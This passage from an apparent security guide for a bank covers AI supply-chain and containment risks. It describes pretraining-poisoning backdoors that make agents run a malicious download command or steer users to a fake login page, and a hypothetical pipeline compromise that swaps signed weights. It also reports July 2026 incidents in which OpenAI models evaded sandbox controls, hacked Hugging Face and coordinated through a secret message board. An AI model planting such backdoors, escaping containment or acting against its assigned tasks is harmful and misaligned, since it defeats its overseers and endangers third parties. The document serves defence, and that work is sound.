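The pretraining experiments do not show how dangerous such a backdoor would be in a finished product. The gibberish it produces is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German on a trigger, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. Souly and colleagues left more complex behaviours and possible defences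 to later work.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed two of those questions in an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that writes terminal commands.

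The attacker wanted the agent to run a command that would download a script from a fixed web address and execute it. In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on some computers. The poisoned documents linked the trigger to the command in ordinary prose. One was a note on a software change, which mentioned in passing that a certain path now required the command.

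After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. A single attempt produced the command 50.9% of the time on average. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest, so the larger models were more vulnerable. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, reaching 10.5% in the largest model.

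These results do not show that 250 poisoned documents are enough for this harder attack. In five single runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest agent produced it on 1.4% of prompts. The 0.1% poisoning rate that gave the high figures corresponds to about 500,000 documents. The 250-document finding therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining and does not establish a general safety threshold.

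The effects of other kinds of poison fade during instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues planted text to make models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poison raised the preference by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining but by only 2.6 points after instruction tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. The difference may arise because instruction tuning changes a model's everyday answers but rarely elicits behaviour tied to a trigger, and so doesn't correct it.

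### What a data check can and cannot find

Many data checks reject data based on the proportion that looks suspicious. A developer might estimate that proportion from a sample and reject the collection if it exceeds 0.1%. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, the attack succeeded with a proportion of poisoned data less than one six-hundredth of that limit, and a random sample would almost certainly have missed it.

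Limits on the share of bad data still protect a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of poisoned training data grew. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. The study used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do and did not measure whether any backdoor worked. Developers need to limit the share of bad data to protect quality and use a different check for backdoors.

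Filtering individual documents is harder, since a filter that removes 99% of 500,000 poisoned documents leaves 5,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all of them, and the prose documents in their attack look mostly normal. However, the documents all teach the same command with the same web address, so a developer could count how often rare addresses and commands recur across unrelated sources. This would probably expose 500,000 poisoned documents, but it might miss 250.

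Developers can also filter data by its provenance, which doesn't require them to recognize poisoned text by its wording. Graf and colleagues propose separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of the same page over time to find newly added text.

Even a careful check of each fine-tuning dataset can mislead. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that has little effect until somebody adds clean data. The researchers told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from ordinary requests with other names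 or no name, the copy answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help by showing the task without the German habit. If every example contains both the number task and the name, training tends to link the habit to the task. Once some examples contain the task without the name or the habit, the name becomes the better predictor. The team found the same pattern with misbehaviour. After training on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, under a system prompt that asked for this, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%.

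These experiments used small models, and the effect needed both a trigger and clean data of a similar kind. Even so, they are a reason not to approve datasets one at a time. If the bank combines purchased customer-service replies with its own, it should test a model trained on the final mixture and repeat the test whenever it adds data, even data it believes is clean.

### Model files that run code

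Opening a downloaded model file can run an attacker's program on the bank's computers before anyone uses the model. Python programs often save models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which Python runs when it opens the file. In a malicious file, these instructions can also call functions that delete files or contact a server, with the permissions of the engineer who opened it.

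Safer formats store only data. A safetensors file, for example, has a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loading software reads the weights into memory without running any code from the file.

The format protects only the file that uses it. A model's folder may also contain Python scripts for an unusual architecture, and some loading tools run these if the user allows it. Converting a pickle file to a safer format requires opening it, so the bank should convert it on an isolated machine with no access to the bank's network. A safe format also has no effect on how the weights make the model behave.

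Booth and colleagues only suggest considering safer formats, in a task with Low priority, which is too weak for acquired models. Refusing pickle files and bundled scripts takes little effort when a safer version exists, and it removes a direct route into the bank's systems.

### Hashing and signing a model

A hash published on the same page as the file gives little protection against an intruder, who can replace both. A digital signature fixes this by tying the files to a key or identity the intruder doesn't control.

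A large model consists of many files, including several files of weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Changing any of these can change how the model behaves. The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, covers the whole set with one signature. In outline, it works like this:

1. The producer's software computes a hash for each file.
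2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The producer signs the manifest, either with a private key or with a short-lived certificate linked to a verified identity, such as a company account. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. After downloading the model, the bank's software computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
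5. The software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and that it comes from the signer the bank expected.

A careless team can easily skip checking that the signer is the one it expected. Anyone can create a key and sign a model, so a valid signature from an unknown party shows only that that party signed it. The bank should get the producer's identity from a source other than the download page and write it into the checking software. The bank should also reject any file not listed in the manifest.

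An attacker who obtains the signing key can sign altered models in the producer's name. A more common problem is that a model has no signature. Batzolis and colleagues report that, without widely adopted standards, many models circulate with no way to verify their integrity. In that case, the bank can record the hash of the copy it tested and refuse any other copy. This protects against later changes, but not against a file that was already bad when the bank tested it.

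### AI bills of materials

A signature identifies who released a model but gives little information about how they made it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of what went into a model, adapted from the software bill of materials that many companies already use. It typically includes the model's name, version, producer and licence, the hashes of its files, any earlier model it builds on, the datasets used for training and testing, and the software libraries. AIBOMs are machine-readable, so if researchers report a poisoned dataset, the bank can search its stored AIBOMs to find which of its models have that dataset listed.

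SP 800-218A recommends tracking the provenance of a model and its derivatives, including the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build it. It lists disclosing the provenance of the training data only as a consideration. A producer can therefore follow the guidance with an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) that names every software library but omits the training data, which could contain poisoned documents.

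Another recommendation is that organizations track which models were trained on sensitive data and decide whether to restrict those models to people who may already see the data. If the bank fine-tunes a model on real customer conversations, the AIBOM should record this, so that a colleague in another department does not reuse the model without knowing what it may have memorized.

### What scanners find and miss

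Model scanners check files for known dangers without running the model. For a pickle file, a scanner lists the functions the file would call and flags any that can run commands or open network connections. Other scanners look for known malware or for libraries with published vulnerabilities.

A scanner that works from a list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list. One that permits only approved functions is stricter, but it also flags harmless models that use unusual functions. Scanners can also miss harmful code in damaged files. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so a harmful instruction near the start can run before Python reaches the damaged part and stops. A scanner that gives up on a damaged file and reports no finding would let the file through, so the bank should reject any file whose scan fails.

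SP 800-218A recommends scanning all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors, but detecting backdoors requires different methods from detecting malware. Malware is code, so a scanner can compare it with known patterns. A backdoor like those in the poisoning experiments is spread through the same weights that produce normal answers, so the file contains no suspicious instruction. Finding the backdoor requires running the model or analysing its internal workings, and Souly and colleagues list detecting backdoors in trained models among the areas that need more research.

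Ordinary behavioural tests are also poor at finding backdoors. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents produced the malicious command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of 300 requests for terminal commands, none of which contained the trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would have seen no sign of the backdoor in either result.

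### A backdoor that passes every check

Suppose the bank downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on staff replies and releases it as the new version of its assistant. Before the producer trained the base model, an attacker had published many pages stating that customers who ask about a "dormant joint account" should go to a web address that leads to a fake login page. The producer's crawler collected the pages, and the producer never noticed.

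| Check | Record it leaves | Why the backdoor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the producer's signature and the hash of every file | The signer's identity, the manifest and the date | The producer signed the poisoned model in good faith |
| Accept only data-only formats and no bundled scripts | A list of files and their formats | The backdoor is in the weights and needs no code |
| Scan the files | The scanner's version, settings and result | There is no malware or vulnerable library to find |
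| Read the producer's AIBOM and list the gaps | The AIBOM, with "web crawl, sources not verified" marked as a gap | The entry is true but does not identify the pages |
| Check the staff replies and the final training mixture | Dataset hashes, sources, results and the reviewer's name | The bank's own data are clean |
| Test the model before and after fine-tuning | The test questions, answers and scores | No test question includes the phrase |
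| Sign the fine-tuned model and issue a new AIBOM | The bank's signature, and the hashes of the base model and training data | The signature covers whatever the weights contain |

The bank ends up with a model that is unaltered and has a well-documented history, but still sends some customers to a thief. This example goes beyond the published evidence, since Hu and colleagues tested terminal commands in fairly small models and no banking assistants. The bank's own fine-tuning might also weaken the backdoor, but the bank would have no way of knowing whether it had.

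Fine-tuning could even activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents such an attack on pretrained vision encoders, which process images. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model can also seem harmless at full precision but behave differently after quantization, a form of compression that stores its weights as less precise numbers to save memory. The bank should therefore test both the model it downloaded and the exact version that customers will use.

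The most dependable protection in this case is for the assistant's software to remove every link that does not lead to one of the bank's own sites. The fake address then never reaches a customer, even if nobody has found the backdoor or knows which phrase triggers it. For agents, Hu and colleagues similarly consider it more practical to check actions before they take effect than to rely on clean training data, which nobody can guarantee. Such checks include lists of permitted commands and human approval for risky ones.

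The earlier checks are still worth doing because they catch simpler attacks. A pickle file that steals passwords fails the format check, and a copy of the model that an intruder altered on the download site fails the signature check.

### Incomplete and forged records

One objection to provenance records is that they are weakest where the bank most needs them. Nobody can trace every page in a web crawl, and a dishonest supplier can lie. Batzolis and colleagues support much of this objection, noting that attackers can alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data and can forge AIBOMs. They also note that a very detailed record may reveal confidential information that helps an attacker.

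Booth and colleagues accept that some data have no known source, but say that verifying provenance where possible and tracking where it is unknown still benefits security. They also advise organizations to document the parts of a model that secure development practices do not cover, and note that reviewing training data later can help find the cause of a fault.

This is a good way to handle incomplete records. In the example, the entry "web crawl, sources not verified" gives the bank a reason to restrict links and keep a replacement model ready, even though it does not reveal the backdoor. If a customer later reports the fake login page, investigators who know that the bank's own data came from documented sources can check the base model sooner. If the field were blank, they would not know whether the data's source was unknown or someone had forgotten to enter it.

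An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) offers less protection against forgery, because a false record can look complete. Signing the record allows someone to be held responsible for it but doesn't guarantee that it is true. Records that the training pipeline creates and signs automatically are harder to fake than a form that an employee fills in afterwards, though a supplier who controls the pipeline can still cheat. The bank should give most weight to what it can verify itself, such as file hashes and its own fine-tuning data, and label the rest of the AIBOM as the supplier's claims.

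## Protecting model weights and development environments

A supplier's signature on a model gives the bank little assurance if someone inside the supplier can replace the model before it is signed. Internal access control determines which employees, automated services and AI agents inside an organization may read, change or run its models, data and code. Customer access control covers what people outside the organization may ask a finished model to do. For the model the bank rents, the internal rules apply to the supplier's engineers, and the customer rules apply to the bank and its customers.

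Internal accounts need tighter limits because they can reach things that customers can't, such as the weights file, the reward model and the tests used to decide whether to release a model. Batzolis and colleagues treat insiders as a separate class of attacker because they can corrupt a training signal as they create it. For example, an annotator can mark harmful answers as good without breaking into any system.

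### Why thieves want the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), explains that a model's weights combine the results of computing, training data and algorithmic improvements. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights pays none of these costs. They need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), which they may be able to infer from the weights.

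Once a model is stolen, the developer can't filter or log the copy's use, suspend its users' accounts, or recall it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Developers of open-weight models deliberately accept this loss of control, so there is no point in guarding individual copies.

The bank's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model would be in between. A thief would gain little capability from it, but the bank would still have to protect any customer details in the weights.

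### Access without copies

Most people who work with a model never need a copy of its weights. An engineer testing how it answers questions, for example, needs only the answers. RAND therefore recommends that authorized staff reach the weights only through a software interface that makes copying hard, which is close to the indirect access that Booth and colleagues call for. The interface should offer a few simple operations and use as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature gives attackers something else to try to break.

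Some tasks, such as moving a model to another data center, require copying its weights. Multi-party authorization helps here, as in the bank's rule that two people must approve any export of its weights. One bribed employee or stolen password is then not enough to export them. This protection depends on the second person checking the request carefully, so the request should show which file will move, where it will go and who asked.

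SP 800-218A recommends keeping weights separate from training data. This also keeps the weights off data storage machines, which are more exposed because they have to accept files from outside, often in large volumes. RAND's stricter security levels put the weights on dedicated devices.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing removes much of this exposure by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected area of memory that the operating system and data center staff cannot read. Typically, the hardware computes a hash of the software before it runs, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only if the hash matches an approved version.

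RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step for weight security, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. It would not protect the weights if the approved software had a flaw that leaked them. It also does not prevent distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers through an ordinary account and trains a smaller model to imitate the original.

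### Limits on outgoing traffic

The size of a frontier model's weights helps defenders because it makes them slower to steal. Weights can take up terabytes (one terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits), and the time needed to send them out is their size in bits divided by the connection speed.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes |
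| 100 Mbit/s | 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days |

A cap on outgoing traffic, also called an egress limit, can increase the time needed to steal model weights from minutes to more than a week. The cap need not disrupt a text service, because a 500-word reply is roughly 3 kilobytes and even 10 Mbit/s can carry about 400 such replies per second.

These times assume the thief sends the full file through a single capped connection. Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits each would cut nine days to a little over two. Ten servers with separate caps of 10 Mbit/s could send the whole file in under a day, so the cap has to cover their combined traffic. An intruder who controls the servers might also remove a cap enforced only in software, which is why RAND's fourth level puts the limit in hardware. Slowing the transfer is useful only if someone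 detects it before it finishes.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limits on data transfer. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They probably disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind. A low cap would barely affect a server that sends only text, but it would stop a training run spread over several data centers, which must exchange enormous amounts of data. A tight limit therefore makes sense between the machines that hold weights and the public internet, while links between training sites need their own protection.

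### RAND's five security levels

Statements about weight security are hard to compare unless they specify the type of attacker. RAND's report introduced five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the type of attacker it is meant to withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
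| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Encryption, access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces, multi-party authorization, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
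| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network for weights not in production use, eight layers |

RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins, and had the experts rate how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND generally assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible. The levels therefore rest on informed judgement, not on measured rates of theft. RAND offers them as information and not as a standard.

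Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent encryption can still lose its model if a researcher has left a forgotten second copy on a poorly protected server. SL2 has a more basic limit, because it does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Compliance with NIST's SSDF is only one item on the SL2 list, so a supplier that offers nothing else as evidence has not shown the bank that it meets the rest of SL2 or that it protects the model from dishonest employees.

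The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

Outsiders know little for certain about which security level developers have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier laboratories have nearly finished SL2 and are moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but says that none of this is public. One person's impression is weak evidence, but if it is about right, most laboratories are still building the insider controls that separate SL3 from SL2. The bank would learn more by asking its supplier about particular measures, such as how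 many people can copy the weights and when an outside team last tested whether it could steal them, than by asking for a level.

### NIST's draft on AI data centers

NIST has started to cover the computers on which models train and run. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, the first public draft of SP 800-239, compare AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide the computing environment into four zones:

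- The computing zone trains models and runs them.
- The data storage zone holds training data and finished models.
- The access zone connects the data center with the outside. It includes a gateway that receives users' requests and sends them to the right server.
- The management zone is where administrators configure the machines and watch for trouble.

The access zone carries more risk than its counterpart in a supercomputer because it receives requests and data from many more sources. Sharing hardware adds risk because, if a chip's memory is not properly cleared, the next customer's job may be able to read remnants of sensitive data. Firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a machine, runs beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation. Guo and Tomlinson's remedy is a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that verifies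 software before it runs.

The draft classes AI agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because agents act autonomously. For some high-security data centers, it mentions rate-limited gateways for inbound and outbound traffic but doesn't suggest a rate. It is a gap analysis with basic recommendations, not yet a standard that a data center could pass or fail.

The draft also leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, personnel and the supply chain to a related project. Those areas make up much of weight security, given how strongly RAND's experts worried about insiders. The comment period ended on September 25, 2026. Lawyers writing for Mondaq point out that the draft is voluntary but that earlier NIST publications have become contract requirements for federal suppliers. They also find that the draft puts more of the burden on data center operators than on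 tenants or model owners.

### A compromised build pipeline

A build pipeline is the automated software that assembles, tests, signs and releases a model. It needs broad permissions, so an attacker who controls it can defeat several safeguards at once. Attackers may get in through an ordinary component. Guo and Tomlinson describe a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, through a malicious package called torchtriton on which it depended.

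Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that the bank's pipeline uses one service account for everything. The account can write to the model registry, record test results, use the signing key and change the monitoring settings. An attacker gets malicious code into a library that the pipeline loads, and the next release goes like this:

1. The pipeline tests the real model, which passes. The malicious code then puts a different weights file in its place.
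2. The code enters the real model's scores in the registry next to the replacement's hash.
3. The pipeline signs the replacement with the bank's own key.
4. The code turns off the alert for changes to approved models.

The hourly check that compares the stored weights with the registry now finds a match because the attacker controlled both. An auditor would see a valid signature, good test scores and a quiet alert log, all of which came from the same compromised account.

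The bank can prevent this by dividing the work among services that cannot change one another's records. The testing service computes the hash of the file it tested and signs the result with its own key. The signing service accepts only a file whose hash appears in a signed result, and the deployment software checks both signatures. Monitoring reads its settings from a store that the pipeline cannot write to. An attacker then has to break into several services, unless one administrator's password opens them all.

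Guo and Tomlinson also recommend that a person give final approval before a model enters production. The approver should get the test result directly from the testing service, or the approval could rest on a forged record. Updates need the same care as first releases because, as Batzolis and colleagues note, they often spread automatically without review.

### Containing the agent under test

Besides guarding against people and the code they plant, developers now have to contain the model itself while they train and test it. To find out whether an agent can hack, for instance, testers give it tools and a practice target, and may reduce its safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it away from other systems. A gap in that isolation can be as serious as a gap in the protection of the weights, and a single gap,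 such as an unguarded route to the internet, may weaken both.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. No gate before public release would have prevented the harm, because it happened during testing.

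The causes were both technical and organizational. By OpenAI's account, the models were running with reduced safeguards, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's news report on the company's findings, *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged in the research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and reports that the agents had also reached other third-party environments.

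Detection was slow even after the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. It reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. That is a poor precedent for weight theft, where a nine-day delay helps only if the company detects the intruder within that time.

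According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is responding to the incident by tightening network and access protections across its research systems, confining the code that agents run, and testing its defences automatically and regularly. It is also expanding its monitoring, including of models' written reasoning, and putting incident response under central direction. The report's most telling finding is that the guardrails OpenAI already used in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a working control but was not using it where a highly capable model was running with fewer restraints.

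Outside investigators have checked part of this account. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models did in OpenAI's own network and at Hugging Face. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis focused on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. Their analysis therefore cannot confirm or correct OpenAI's account of the preceding two months, when the company might have stopped the behaviour early.

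*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), discussing recent AI incidents generally, says that existing methods could have prevented many of them. It concludes that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger reasons to use them. OpenAI's finding about its own guardrails fits that view well.

### Control incidents and the October 2026 practices

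On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies defined a new kind of event, the "SI control incident" ("SI" is the government's new term for AI), in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set for the task or for human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

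A National Law Review summary distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both. The July breach was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and, based on OpenAI's description, would also count as a control incident for OpenAI. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as an agent making a payment without authority.

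The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a prompt injection or a planted backdoor makes an agent send out files, the agencies treat the action as instructed. This distinction is useful for finding the cause, since a hijacked agent needs different repairs from one that departed from its task unprompted. It is much less useful in the first hour, when responders may not know which they have. They should stop the agent in either case and classify the event later.

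The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff and the organization | Least privilege, single-use machines, a list of permitted network destinations, drills |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Logs that agents cannot reach; decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
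| Respond | Preserve and analyze evidence; shut down unwanted activity | Saved weights and tool calls, a pause for similar agents, revoked credentials |
| Recover | Verify containment before work resumes | Rebuilding from known good copies; replaying the incident against the new controls |
| Report | Work with affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Timelines for victims; voluntary reports of near-misses to CAISSI |

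Several of these recommendations go beyond ordinary incident response, which also covers deployed systems. Designers should expect agents to find misconfigurations often, and should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors it. Investigators should have people verify key facts, and should use models from a different family for cross-checks. The agencies also call for "training-safe recovery" after an incident in a training run, which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. A crude correction might teach the model to avoid getting caught.

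According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on established incident-handling guidance, a NIST workshop in May and CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models. At that workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, had already classified incidents by AI's role, such as victim or tool for deceiving people. The practices have no record of results yet, but they closely match known failures at OpenAI. Near-miss reports would have given managers a reason to act on the early warnings, and replaying the July incident would test the company's claim about its product guardrails.

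### Costs to research speed

Security measures slow research when they restrict researchers' access to the models they study. RAND expects this burden to rise steeply with each security level (SL). SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of convenience and productivity than the levels below it. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault in production. The experts disagreed most about measures like these, both on their cost and on whether they are needed.

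They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces ease this conflict by letting hundreds of researchers run experiments on a model while almost none of them can copy its weights.

Interface controls cannot protect ideas in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques behind AI progress. These techniques are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a researcher can reveal one in conversation, where egress limits don't apply. Protection at the highest levels would mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily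 work more than securing a file does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for different levels within one company, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That is reasonable for a developer most worried about theft of the model, since it preserves the open discussion that research depends on.

Containing agents adds work for developers. The October practices call for a risk assessment before a training run or evaluation starts, and for leaders to be satisfied with the risk, but the agencies let one assessment cover several runs. Extending existing product monitors to test environments should take less work than building new ones, though some will raise false alarms in cybersecurity tests, where the agent's assigned task is to attack a practice target. Monitors in these tests have to distinguish the permitted target from everything else, so testers must define that target in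 writing before the agent starts.

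## Evaluation before release

Testing helps someone decide whether to release a model, and containment keeps the test from doing harm. For its fraud model, the bank can base the release decision largely on accuracy on held-out payments. It can't rely that heavily on any single measure for the assistant, so it needs several kinds of evaluation.

### Four kinds of evaluation

| Evaluation | What testers do | Example for the assistant | What a good result leaves open |
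|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Rerun a fixed set of cases after a change and compare the results with the previous version's | 500 past questions, including those that earlier versions got wrong | Failures on questions that nobody has collected |
| Capability evaluation | Push the model to do its best at a task | With refusals removed, can the base model build a fake login page that works? | Whether customers could get that help despite the safeguards |
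| Safeguard evaluation | Try to get past the refusals, filters and limits | Testers pose as customers who want scam letters | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Application test | Test the complete system with its prompt, documents and tools | A test customer reports a lost card, and testers check which card the assistant freezes | Dangerous abilities of the base model that the application never uses |

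Regression tests need to compare the old and new versions case by case, because an average can hide new faults. If a bank's new version raises correct answers from 460 to 465 out of 500, it may have fixed 25 answers and broken 20. If most of the broken answers concern stolen cards, the bank should not release the new version.

One run of each case is not enough, because the assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, for instance because of how the provider groups requests on its servers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several trials per question. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

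Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how this variation affects agents. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily between models released in early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which includes giving the same result each time, improved only slightly. If an agent with 70% accuracy always fails the same 30% of tasks, the bank can block those tasks. If the agent instead has a 30% chance of failing any task, it would complete a given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7^5), and the bank would not know which requests to block. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

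Testers leave a model's safeguards on when evaluating those safeguards, but remove them when measuring dangerous capabilities so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. CAISI often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The bank can't remove the safeguards from a rented model, so it depends on others for capability results.

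Application tests are mostly the bank's job. A model that performs well on its own may still quote an old fee because the retrieval software found last year's price list. NIST has proposed the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method organizations can use to design assessments for their own AI systems. Organizations choose the tests themselves, which is sensible because only the bank knows which documents and tools its assistant uses. In an earlier pilot, ARIA, NIST (2025) combined several kinds of test results in one structured summary.

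### Why a model fails a dangerous task

Suppose a supplier asks a new model to break into 200 practice servers, each with a known security flaw, and it fails every time. The supplier can't tell from the score of zero whether the model refused, had poor instructions or tools, or lacks the skill.

The testers should start by reading transcripts. Open refusals are easy to find, but a model can also refuse by giving a vague plan that omits the important step. The International Network knows of no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and recommends searching the logs for them. If the testers find refusals, they can repeat the tasks on a version of the model without refusal training. If that version breaks in, the model has the skill, and only its safeguards prevent a customer from using it for an attack.

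Other transcripts may show a model attempting the task with a bad setup. It may have written the right command in a format the test software could not read, or reached its text limit halfway through. Capability elicitation means finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. For example, testers might increase the model's reasoning effort so that it works through more steps before acting.

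Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers adjust the prompt to suit the tasks they report. The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. With 200 servers, testers might use five to explore, 145 to tune the prompts and settings, and 50 for the final result. They should not look at those 50 until they finish tuning.

If the model still fails, it most likely can't do the task. Testers could check this with a harmless task that needs the same knowledge, such as finding and repairing the flaw in each server's code, which the model has little reason to refuse. A model that can't find and repair the flaw probably can't exploit it either.

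When testers conclude that a model can't do something, the conclusion holds only for the amount of effort they made. If the model breaks into a server on 5% of attempts, it will probably fail a single trial, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The second figure is the one that matters for an attacker who can see whether each attempt worked. Better tools may also raise the success rate after release.

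A recent chemistry test shows why testers should record refusals and wrong answers separately. DualChem, a set of 600 questions from Scale AI and CAISSI, covers chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models got about 50% right on average, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Their low scores therefore probably reflect mistakes more than refusals, and a more accurate model that refused no more often would give more dangerous help.

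An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who use it with those who have only ordinary resources, such as a search engine. A correct answer from the model doesn't show this by itself, because a person might have found the same information in a textbook. CAISSI requested comments on a draft about such studies in November 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

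### Building a release gate

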